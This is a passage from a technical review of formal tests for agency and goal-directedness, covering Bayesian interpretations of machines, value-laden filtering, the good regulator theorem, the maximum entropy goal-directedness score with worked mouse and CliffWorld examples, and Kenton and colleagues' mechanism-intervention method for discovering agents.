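Virgo and colleagues point out that a machine's internal dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is correct, though they leave open whether something else could, such as the designer's intentions. Another of their machines keeps separate counts of the two inputs, both starting at 1. After three +1s and one −1, the counts are 4 and 2. If we interpret the machine as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias, it expects another +1 with probability 4/6, or about 0.67. We can also use only the difference between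 the counts, which is 2, and apply the two-coin interpretation. Under that interpretation, the machine is 90% sure of a plus coin and expects another +1 with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Both interpretations are consistent, but they attribute different forecasts to the same state.

Every deterministic machine also has a more contrived interpretation. Let the hidden world be a copy of the machine that moves in step with it, and let each internal state stand for certainty that the copy is in that same state. The inputs then reveal exactly how the copy has moved, so the beliefs update correctly. Let the reward be 1 for returning the output ω(h) and 0 for anything else, so that the only optimal policy is to do what the machine does. The observer can choose any probabilities for the next input in each state, and both conditions still hold. A stone also meets both conditions when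 treated as a machine with one state and one output.

This is the imitation goal that caused problems for the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices, with matching beliefs added. It also shows how hard it is to exclude trivial interpretations. Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has an interpretation in which there is nothing to be uncertain about. An observer could rule out that interpretation by requiring different states to have different beliefs, but the copy meets that requirement. A preference for short descriptions helps as little here as it did in the Bayesian comparison.

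The definition is also too strict in one respect. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that it covers only exact Bayesian updating. This is a serious restriction, since every physical computer has finite memory and occasional faults. Virgo and colleagues prove that, for a finite machine, only the list of possible transitions matters, not their probabilities. If every state can follow every other state on every input, the only consistent interpretations assign the same belief to all states. So if an otherwise deterministic computer has a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of jumping to a random state, its states can't stand for different beliefs, however reliably it works in practice. The two-coin interpretation also fails if the counter stops at 100, because another +1 should raise the belief but the state stays the same. Orseau and colleagues' test handles faults more easily because it allows for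 an unknown error rate.

### Goals and beliefs in a single object

McGregor and colleagues use only the system's behaviour, not its internal states. They assume that the observer knows the probabilities of the system's outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. They represent this behaviour as a transducer, which gives the probabilities of the next output and, after each output and input, becomes another transducer that describes the rest of the behaviour. In the same way, what remains of a chess player's strategy after ten moves is itself a strategy.

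The goal is again an imagined world with a success signal that the system cannot see. The observer may attribute this world to the system if no other policy has a higher chance than the system's own of succeeding at least once in it. McGregor and colleagues call what the observer attributes a normative-epistemic state, because it combines a goal with beliefs. The success signal is part of the imagined world, and there is no general way to separate the two, whereas in a POMDP one can change the rewards without changing the world.

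At least one attribution of beliefs and goals fits any system, because all policies are equally good in an imagined world where success never happens.

The more interesting question is how an attribution should change after the system has acted and received an input. One would expect the observer to update the imagined world by Bayes' rule, using the output and the input. McGregor and colleagues show that this can give the wrong answer, and that the observer should also assume that success has not yet happened. They call this value-laden filtering. (Filtering is the usual name for updating beliefs about something that changes over time.)

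They explain the reason with an example. A system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, or fails and leads to situation Y. The system can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B brings success in Y. Choosing A gives a 90% chance of at least one success, because A fails in Y. Choosing B raises the chance to 100%, because the system has already succeeded once if it is in X. A system that maximizes the chance of at least one success therefore chooses B, although it is nine times as likely to be in X.

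Ordinary updating leaves the observer with an imagined world in which X has probability 0.9 and A is the better choice, which doesn't fit the system's behaviour. Value-laden filtering assumes that the first step failed, so the imagined world is certainly Y and B is the best choice. Similarly, someone whose call for help has probably got through may spend the next hour acting as if it hadn't, because more effort matters only in that case.

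The observer can also describe the same behaviour by changing the imagined world so that success is possible only once. This doesn't alter any policy's chance of at least one success, and McGregor and colleagues prove that ordinary updating then always works. In the example, X keeps its probability of 0.9, but no further success is possible there, so B is still the best choice. One observer can therefore say that the system is certain of Y and another that it is 90% sure of X, and both will correctly predict everything it does. Anyone who wants to learn a system's beliefs from its behaviour would first have to decide how to write down its goal.

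For systems without cognitive limits, value-laden filtering always gives a permissible attribution. Suppose a policy is optimal at the start, but another policy would do better after a particular history in which success has not yet occurred. Switching to the better policy after that history, and changing nothing else, would raise the overall chance of success, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was optimal.

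This is a fact about which attributions fit, so it doesn't show that anything inside the system performs an update. McGregor and colleagues add that their framework can't represent how someone holds a belief. A person may believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of that number is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the world, so the framework treats them as one.

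### What changes when memory is limited

Real systems have limited memory and computing power. McGregor and colleagues model this by restricting the set of policies that the system could follow. A bounded system is optimal if its policy does at least as well as every other policy in that set. If the set also contains the patched policies, the patching argument still works and value-laden filtering remains permissible. The set of all deterministic policies contains them, but the set of policies that need no more than a fixed number of memory states usually doesn't, because it takes memory to detect that a particular history has occurred.

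They illustrate the failure with a version of the absent-minded driver, a well-known problem in decision theory. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to leave at the second. He has no memory, so he can't know whether he has already passed one. He can only choose a probability p of continuing at each exit. The probability that he continues once and then leaves is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2.

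Random behaviour is therefore uniquely optimal for this driver, which it could never be for a system without limits. But the attribution doesn't update properly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated goal is to leave at the next one. A driver with no memory who leaves 99% of the time would do much better at this than one who leaves half the time. So the updated goal doesn't explain what the driver does at the second exit, even though the original goal explains his policy as a whole.

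McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may also help to distinguish useful attributions from contrived ones. This seems plausible, since real limits produce characteristic mistakes, but the observer would need independent evidence of the system's limits. Without it, the observer could assume that the only policy available to the system is the one it actually follows, and that policy would then be optimal for every possible goal.

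The companion paper by McGregor and colleagues supplies the exact definitions and proofs. The "coinductive approach" in its title is a way of reasoning about processes that never end. Ordinary induction builds up from a simplest case, but a transducer has no last step to start from. Coinduction describes a transducer by its next output and what it then becomes. To prove that two transducers are equal, for example, it is enough to show that their next outputs have the same probabilities and that they become equal transducers after every step. McGregor and colleagues say they could have reached the same results without this method. The paper's main addition is therefore the condition under which bounded systems can be updated, along with worked cases where updating fails. In one of these, a policy is optimal at the start, but after one step of ordinary updating its chance of success is 13/16,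 compared with 15/16 for another policy.

### Thermostats and the good regulator theorem

Two papers from 2025 address whether success at a task requires an internal model of the world. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Researchers in artificial life have since built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reconcile that claim with these robots by treating a model as an interpretation that an observer applies.

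They start with a deterministic machine connected to a deterministic environment. The observer chooses a "good set" of joint states, for example those in which the room is at a comfortable temperature. The machine is a good regulator if this set has a non-empty part that the system never leaves once it starts there. Beliefs in this setting are lists of what is possible, without probabilities.

A simple thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by one degree at each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat reads the new temperature and switches the heater off at 22 degrees, switches it on at 20, and leaves it unchanged at 21. Starting from 20 with the heater on, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. The state "on" therefore occurs only at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" only at 21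 or 22. An observer can treat the possible temperatures for each state as the thermostat's belief in that state. These beliefs are vague because the thermostat keeps only part of the information in its exact reading, but they never exclude the true temperature.

Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has an interpretation of this general kind, though it may be trivial. If the room stayed between 20 and 22 degrees whatever the heater did, both states could stand for the belief that any of these temperatures is possible. They explain the robots without models in this way. The theorem therefore makes "having a model" a very weak property. Whether something is a good regulator also depends on the good set, which the observer chooses, and if that set includes every joint state, everything is a good regulator.

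Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, connect the same ideas to control theory, where engineers have long argued that a controller needs an internal model of the disturbances it corrects. They show that such a model is a special case of a Bayesian interpretation, in which the beliefs change over time but ignore the inputs. An example would be a heating controller that follows the time of day by its own clock. They also define a model as trivial when the modelled system consists of two parts that never affect each other and the model copies only one of them, so it gives no information about the other. This definition identifies one kind of empty model, but it doesn't settle how much a model must capture before it is worth attributing.

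### Consistency without predictive gain

A consistency test can still refute a specific claim about a machine. Suppose someone claims that the counter is tracking a coin that a trickster swaps for the other kind with probability 1% before each flip. A +1 followed by a −1 returns the counter to its starting state, 0, but the belief about the coin should have moved from 50% to about 49.3%, because the later flip is better evidence about the current coin. The claim is therefore false, whatever beliefs are assigned to the counter's states.

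The test can't show that one consistent interpretation is better than another, or that a chess computer is a better candidate for agency than a stone. McGregor and colleagues consider this a crucial gap in their own framework. Without a measure of usefulness, more evidence about a system can only rule out interpretations that contradict that evidence, and the contrived ones never do.

Adding predictive gain to Biehl and Virgo's version is difficult because their observer already knows every transition and output of the machine, so an agent description can't make predictions more accurate. It could only make them shorter to state or quicker to calculate. The counter meets both of their conditions but would fail by that standard, because "add up the inputs and report the sign" is shorter than any account of hidden coins and rewards for naming them.

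## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: how well a goal predicts behaviour

An interpretation can be consistent with a system without helping to predict it. MacDermott and colleagues measure this help with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than blind guessing does. MEG is a matter of degree, not a probability that the system is an agent, and it always refers to a particular goal or set of possible goals.

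### From a goal to a prediction

The measure requires a causal model, which lists variables, shows which ones directly influence which others, and specifies the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. The observer chooses one or more variables to treat as the candidate's decisions, and a utility function U that depends on some of the variables.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a beginner and a grandmaster both want to win but play differently. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take, for each achievable level of expected utility, the most random policy that reaches it. They choose the most random one because any other would add an assumption about the system beyond how well it does. They measure randomness by entropy, which for a choice with probabilities p is −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all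 are equally likely.

The result is a family of model policies, running from the worst possible performance to the best. The observer finds the one that best predicts the observed policy π, and subtracts the score of a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π_m(D | inputs) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The maximum is over the model policies π_m, the sum is over the decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural.

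For a single decision, the model policies choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all the options are equally likely. As β rises, probability shifts towards the better options, and at infinity only the best are chosen. Negative values favour the worse options. When β is positive, a mistake is less likely the more expected utility it loses, whereas in Orseau and colleagues' error-rate model all mistakes are equally likely.

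### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell which end the cheese is at, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

A model policy with parameter β goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). This equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores log(1/2) = −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19.

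If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite. The model then predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, which gives a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. For the mouse that always succeeds, each run doubles the odds, so ten runs make them 1,024 to 1. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, ten typical runs, with eight successes, give odds of only about 7 to 1.

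Behaviour can be predictable without being directed at a given goal. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. Assuming that the mouse seeks the cheese predicts its moves no better than guessing does, whatever the value of β, so its MEG with respect to the cheese is zero.

### Rescaling, bounds and causal influence

Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't normally change what it means, and it doesn't change MEG either. If we double the utilities, so that the cheese is worth +2 and its absence −2, the same policies are the most random at their level of performance, and the best β is half as large. The standard inverse reinforcement learning method that MacDermott and colleagues build on lacks this property because its β is fixed. With that method, a mouse that always gets the cheese has a predictive score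 of −0.13 under the original utility function and −0.018 under the doubled one, as if it were more strongly directed at the second.

The proof also works when the constant is negative, so U and −U always give the same MEG. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times out of five has β = −log 2 and scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score for such a mouse can multiply by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random. But for anyone trying to learn what the mouse wants, this is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal again, because "seeks cheese, with β = log 2" and "hates cheese, with β = −log 2" predict the same moves.

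The score can't fall below zero, because the uniform policy is one of the model policies. It can't exceed the sum of log n_D over the decisions, because no log probability is greater than 0. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one, or the only worst one. If one of four moves is best, choosing it scores log 4, or 1.39. If two moves tie for best, the model has to split its probability between them, and the score drops to 0.69.

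MEG is zero if the decisions have no causal influence on anything in the utility function, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the uniform policy is the only model policy. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so zero is also the highest possible score and all behaviours are equally goal-directed. A mouse that ends up in the same black hole whichever way it runs also scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suspect that the result may not cover this mouse, since its moves do lead to the black hole, but the proof needs only that all policies do equally well. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the system isn't pursuing the goal or that it had no chance to show whether it is.

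The remaining theorem concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose the only link between a mouse's choices and whether it eats tomorrow is whether it has cheese tonight. Then the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards having cheese tonight as towards eating tomorrow. For example, suppose it will eat tomorrow with probability 0.9 if it has cheese tonight and 0.2 if it doesn't. If we assign a utility of 0.9 to having cheese tonight and 0.2 to not having it, every policy has the same expected utility under both goals, so the goal of having cheese tonight yields any prediction that the goal of eating tomorrow does.

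This result helps anyone searching a long-running program, because evidence of a distant goal has to show up early. But it holds only if the intermediate variables carry the whole connection. In the corridor, whether the mouse eats depends on where the cheese is as well as which end the mouse reaches. A mouse that always finds the cheese goes left half the time and right half the time, so its MEG with respect to position alone is zero.

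### CliffWorld

When a system makes many decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues work backwards from the last step, as one does to find an optimal policy, but they replace the value of the best next action with a softer average:

Q_t = E[ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_(t+1)) ]

The sum runs over the next actions. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β · Q_t). To find the best β, the algorithm compares the utility of the observed policy with that of the model policy, and raises β if the observed policy's utility is higher. For a known utility function, this procedure finds the global maximum because there are no lower local maxima where it could stop.

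If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. In that case, the algorithm adjusts both β and a neural network that represents the utility function. This search can miss the highest score, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal region grew from one square to four. In the other, the policies departed from the optimal action at error rates from 0.1 to 0.9.

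| Policy | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Error rate 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Error rate 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Error rate 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Error rate 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
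| Error rate 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

As the definition predicts, scores generally fall as the goal gets easier or the errors increase. An easier goal lowers the score for the true reward because more policies do well on it, so success is weaker evidence (the small rise from three squares to four is an exception). In the first row, the network's score is below the score for the true reward, which shows that the lower bound can underestimate goal-directedness.

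The score drops surprisingly far, from 37.8 with no errors to 2.4 with an error rate of 0.1, and MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the drop. It probably happens because these policies step off the cliff as readily as they make a harmless detour, while a model policy with a high β almost never steps off. Only a low β can account for the falls, and a low β predicts the good moves badly. The network scores a higher 26.1, presumably because it can fit a utility function in which the cliff isn't so bad. So a system that pursues a clear goal clumsily may score close to zero for its actual goal.

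When the goal region is larger, a utility function can predict behaviour better than the true reward does. With three goal squares, the true reward scores 16.8 and the network's utility function scores 33.6. The optimal policy heads for the nearest part of the region, so a utility function that rewards only that part predicts the policy better. The higher score is fine as evidence that the system has some goal, but the utility function is wrong about what the system wants. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that someone who always takes the nearest empty seat on a bus cares about that seat in particular.

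Rajcic and Søgaard make the same complaint in general terms. A mouse's recorded behaviour often fits several goals, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or only ceasing to be hungry. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, offers a milder view. It accepts that such scores depend on which candidate goals are considered, but credits them with making the interpretation explicit. This improves on informal talk of goals, though the observer must still choose the candidates.

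### Choosing the variables

The score depends heavily on which variables the utility function may include. At one extreme, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is fully goal-directed towards its own actions, because the imitation goal assigns utility 1 to whatever the policy does. They therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

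Their remedy, leaving the actions out of the utility function, works only if no other variable reveals the actions. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees and could be described as wanting to do so. Suppose it has five possible settings and the room always reaches the selected temperature. The room's temperature isn't an action, but it reveals the setting, so a utility function that assigns 1 to 20 degrees makes the broken thermostat uniquely optimal, with the maximum score of log 5, or 1.61, per decision.

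An environment program contains many such variables. In the Game of Life, the cells next to a candidate's output record that output one tick later. The pseudo-terminal goals theorem is less useful here for the same reason. Every later effect of a decision passes through the state of the whole grid just after it, but that state usually also records the decision itself, so a high score towards it means very little.

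At the other extreme, the observer may leave out the variable that matters. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An observer who scored those runs only for reaching the goal square would have attributed these moves to chance. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a given set of variables provides, and that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

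The score also depends on which options the observer lists. A stone whose only option is to stay where it is scores log 1, which is zero. If the observer lists its options as staying, going left and going right, the goal of staying put predicts the stone's behaviour perfectly, and the stone scores log 3. The observer can't determine from a deterministic program which list is correct, because the program contains only what the stone actually does.

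The stone example also shows a weakness in the baseline. MEG compares the agent description only with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with simple rules such as "stay put". A working thermostat that chooses correctly between two options a hundred times scores 69, although the rule "heat if it is cold" predicts its behaviour just as well. The Bayesian comparison with devices keeps the odds that such a simple system is an agent low. A search of an environment program that ranked candidates by MEG alone would find many objects like Dennett's lectern.

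MEG does not penalize complicated goals. When the utility function is unknown, the score is the maximum over a class of possible utility functions, so enlarging the class can never lower it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a complexity penalty as an alternative to excluding actions. A search over candidates would probably need both, since a candidate scored against a large class of goals has an unfair advantage over one scored against a small class.

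### Running other policies

MEG also can't be calculated from a recording alone, because the observer has to know what would have happened under other policies to work out how much utility each action would have earned. This severely limits its use on animals in the wild. It limits its use on environment programs less, because the observer has the source code and can overwrite the candidate's outputs and rerun the program. But someone must first specify which cells hold the outputs and what may replace them, which again assumes that the interface is already known. A learned world model may also predict poorly when the behaviour is unlike anything in its training data.

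MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, using a grid of forty squares, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable for larger problems. Dennett's chess player on the Life grid is a far larger problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the method fails when there are two agents. If two mice each react to the other's choice at the same moment, the causal graph contains a loop, and the usual way of multiplying probabilities no longer applies. This objection seems weaker for programs than for causal diagrams drawn by hand. A program computes one tick after another, so there are no causal loops, and the observer can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment. The program can then compute what the second mouse would do if the first behaved differently.

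### Trying hard and doing well

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may do its best and still find the cheese only four times in five. Its MEG is 0.19, the same as for a mouse with a perfect nose that often can't be bothered. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in capability. The objection carries some weight, since Tom Everitt is also one of MEG's four authors. Their replacement is

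GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the system's expected reward, R₀ is the reward for acting at random, and R_c is the most that a system with the same capabilities could earn. Both mice earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and random behaviour earns 0. The mouse with the poor nose could do no better, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The mouse with the perfect nose could earn 1, so it scores 0.6. Behaviour worse than random gets a negative score, unlike in MEG.

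Everitt and colleagues estimated R_c by testing language models on parts of a task separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, didn't fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. This method is sensible for a system that can take tests, but a pattern in an environment program can't be tested on subtasks separately. An observer who guesses the pattern's capabilities can make it look as goal-directed as they like by changing the guess.

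Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also compare a policy with random behaviour, but they average over many goals instead of looking for the best one. They draw reward functions at random, find a near-optimal policy for each, and measure how much more likely this process is to produce the observed policy than choosing a policy at random. In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the best clue that a policy had a goal was that it tended not to stay in the same state. A single contrived goal affects an average over many goals less than it affects a maximum, but the result still depends on which goals the observer draws from.

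Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activations whether its training had rewarded single words or whole texts, and the classifiers also worked on a second dataset. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave such traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying the task. The two results don't contradict each other, because one test used activations and the other used weights, but neither comes close to identifying a system's goals.

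Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recover where their maze-solving model represented itself and the goal as being. The recovered maps were coarse, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. Such maps help interpret failures that MEG can't, because a wrong turn may be the right move on a mistaken map. MacDermott and colleagues also plan to look inside networks, by letting the utility function take a network's hidden states as input.

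### Scores that change with the situation

MEG averages over the situations that the observed policy encounters. The scores of two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore differ by any amount if that move leads them to different parts of the world. A goal may also predict behaviour well only because it coincides with the real one in those situations. For example, if a mouse has only ever met yellow cheese, the goals of seeking cheese and seeking yellow things predict its behaviour equally well.

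In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far behavioural data alone can solve this problem. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what an observer can predict about the agent in environments where nobody has seen it act. These limits are theoretical, so better statistics won't remove them. More observations of the mouse among yellow cheeses won't help either, but seeing it with a white cheese would. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly suggest computing MEG after deliberate changes to the environment, as in Kenton and colleagues' intervention tests, but leave this to future work.

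## Discovering Agents: would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

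The definition depends on what a system would do if its actions had different effects, so the test needs experiments as well as a record of behaviour. The test gives a yes-or-no answer, unlike MEG, which measures the degree of goal-directedness.

### Mechanisms as variables

The experiments need a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. The new equation may fix the variable at a single value or give it a new rule. If changing one variable alters another while all the rest stay fixed, the model has a direct causal link from the first to the second.

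Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable in these models a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and tries to go left or right. Ice makes it slip, so it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The mechanism of X is the probability p of moving as intended, the mechanism of U is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

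In most of nature, mechanisms don't depend on one another. Altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in every country, however high or low the country is. Decision rules do depend on other mechanisms, as the mouse's rule depends on the ice and on where the cheese tends to be. The influence even seems to run backwards, since the mechanism of a later event affects the mechanism of an earlier one.

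The mouse's rule can adapt to a change in the ice only if the mouse finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly. Intervening on an ordinary variable is like pushing the mouse in one trial, after it has finished learning. Intervening on a mechanism is like changing the ice in every trial, so the mouse has time to learn a new rule.

### The mouse on ice

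The first algorithm looks for links between mechanisms by changing one at a time. The best choice for the mouse depends on both p and q:

| p (moves as intended) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it tries to go right | Chance if it tries to go left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
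| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the top row, for example, trying to go right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If q falls to 0.1 while p stays the same, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The algorithm therefore draws a link from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. Changing p alone also reverses the choice, so the algorithm draws a link from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D.

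The mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake, but cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. The algorithm detects this difference by cutting a variable off from its effects and checking whether the mouse still responds to changes in how that variable is determined. If the experimenter sets q to 0.5, the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its interest in position was only instrumental. U has no effects in the model to cut, so the mouse keeps responding to changes in the mechanism of U as long as its choice makes a difference.

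The algorithm also checks that the response depends on the choice's effects. If p is 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it tries, so moving the cheese no longer changes its rule. Kenton and colleagues call a link terminal if it survives when the valued variable loses its effects and disappears when the choice loses its effects. Of the links from the mechanisms of X and U, only the one from U's mechanism is terminal.

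The second algorithm uses these labels to identify decisions, utilities, and the agents they belong to. A variable is a decision if a terminal link enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal link leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal links belong to the same agent. In the example, D is a decision, U is its utility, and X is neither.

This procedure needs no prior over goals, and it rejects the contrived goals that caused problems for the earlier tests. For example, we can predict a broken thermostat's behavior perfectly by assuming that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees. But if someone rewired the heating so that the same signal produced 25 degrees, the thermostat would still send that signal, so the procedure rejects this goal.

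The output graph doesn't include a utility function, though. A mouse that feared cheese would also change its rule whenever p or q crossed one half, and would produce the same graph. To learn whether the mouse wants the cheese or fears it, the observer has to see which way it goes and assume it is roughly rational, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

The graph can still correct mistakes about real systems. One proposal is to reward a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system gains nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually fit such a model to past data about users. A change in how people react to the content would then change the predicted clicks, which would change the system's policy. This path runs through the mechanisms, so an ordinary causal diagram leaves it out.

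### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the two algorithms recover the correct graph of any system that is already a game, meaning that some of its variables are decisions and others are the utilities those decisions serve. The proof shows that the procedure finds agents of the kind game theory describes, but not that everything that would act differently if its actions had different effects is an agent.

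The test assumes that every agent learns of each change and responds with the best available policy. Of the test's assumptions, this is the most likely to fail in an arbitrary program. Suppose someone diverts the glider streams of Dennett's chess player so that its attempts to move a queen move a pawn. The machine might read the unexpected position from its board, but unless it can revise its model of its own moves, it will keep sending the same signals. A simulated person who hasn't been told about a change also carries on as before. To inform a candidate agent of a change, the observer has to know which events in the program reach the candidate as information, so the observer must identify the candidate's interface before starting the test.

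The proof also requires interventions that can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. In the Game of Life, the rule for the cells also runs the chess player, so changing that rule would destroy the player. An observer can instead overwrite selected cells at every tick to change the effects of the player's outputs while leaving the player intact. But the observer must keep doing this until the player has had time to adapt.

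Another assumption is that only decisions have terminal links into their mechanisms. A program that simulates physics need not satisfy it. For example, an electric current divides between two parallel wires according to their resistance. If the far end of one wire becomes more resistant, less current enters at the near end, and this response disappears if both wires have the same resistance whatever happens. The current therefore seems to pass both checks, as an agent that wants to avoid resistance. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, so their theorem stands, but anyone searching a simulated world for agents would need another way to exclude them.

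Kenton and colleagues worry most about the assumption that each agent has a separate utility and can affect it through its own decisions. If a robot assistant shares its utility with the person it helps, the second algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices matter only through its reputation. Suppose a shop's known policy of prosecuting thieves deters theft, but no individual prosecution affects the shop's own utility. The algorithm then does not count prosecuting as a decision. The remaining assumption, that agents break ties in a fixed way, is harmless for a deterministic program.

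Some of the method works under weaker conditions. The algorithms will still find a decision if the model includes something the agent values, or a step towards it, and the experimenter can make a change that alters the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. But they may then also mislabel other variables as decisions.

### Choosing the variables

The algorithms are given a list of variables, and the choice of list can change which ones they label as decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues show this with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the utility,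 because the designer now seems to care about producing a certain kind of thermometer. Each description is reasonable given the variables in the model.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning systems, a part called the critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and a part called the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. In a model with variables for both parts, the algorithms find two agents. The actor's goal is to follow the critic's estimates, and the critic's goal is to make its estimates match the reward. A coarser model of the same system has a single agent whose goal is to get the reward. A detailed enough model of a person might similarly contain several agents, none of which has the person's goals.

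Detailed models also take a lot of computation to test. To rule out a link between two of 40 binary variables, the simplest version of the search has to try 2^38 settings of the others, or about 275 billion. Faster methods exist, but they need more assumptions. Zachary Kenton, writing online as zac_kenton, suggests merging variables when the search would take too much computation. He has no results on this, but expects merging won't change whether the model contains any agents at all.

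Kenton and colleagues advise against putting variables in the same model if their values can rule each other out. This makes it awkward to compare many candidates in a program, because two patches of the Life grid that share a cell can't take their values independently. The observer would have to test overlapping candidates in separate models.

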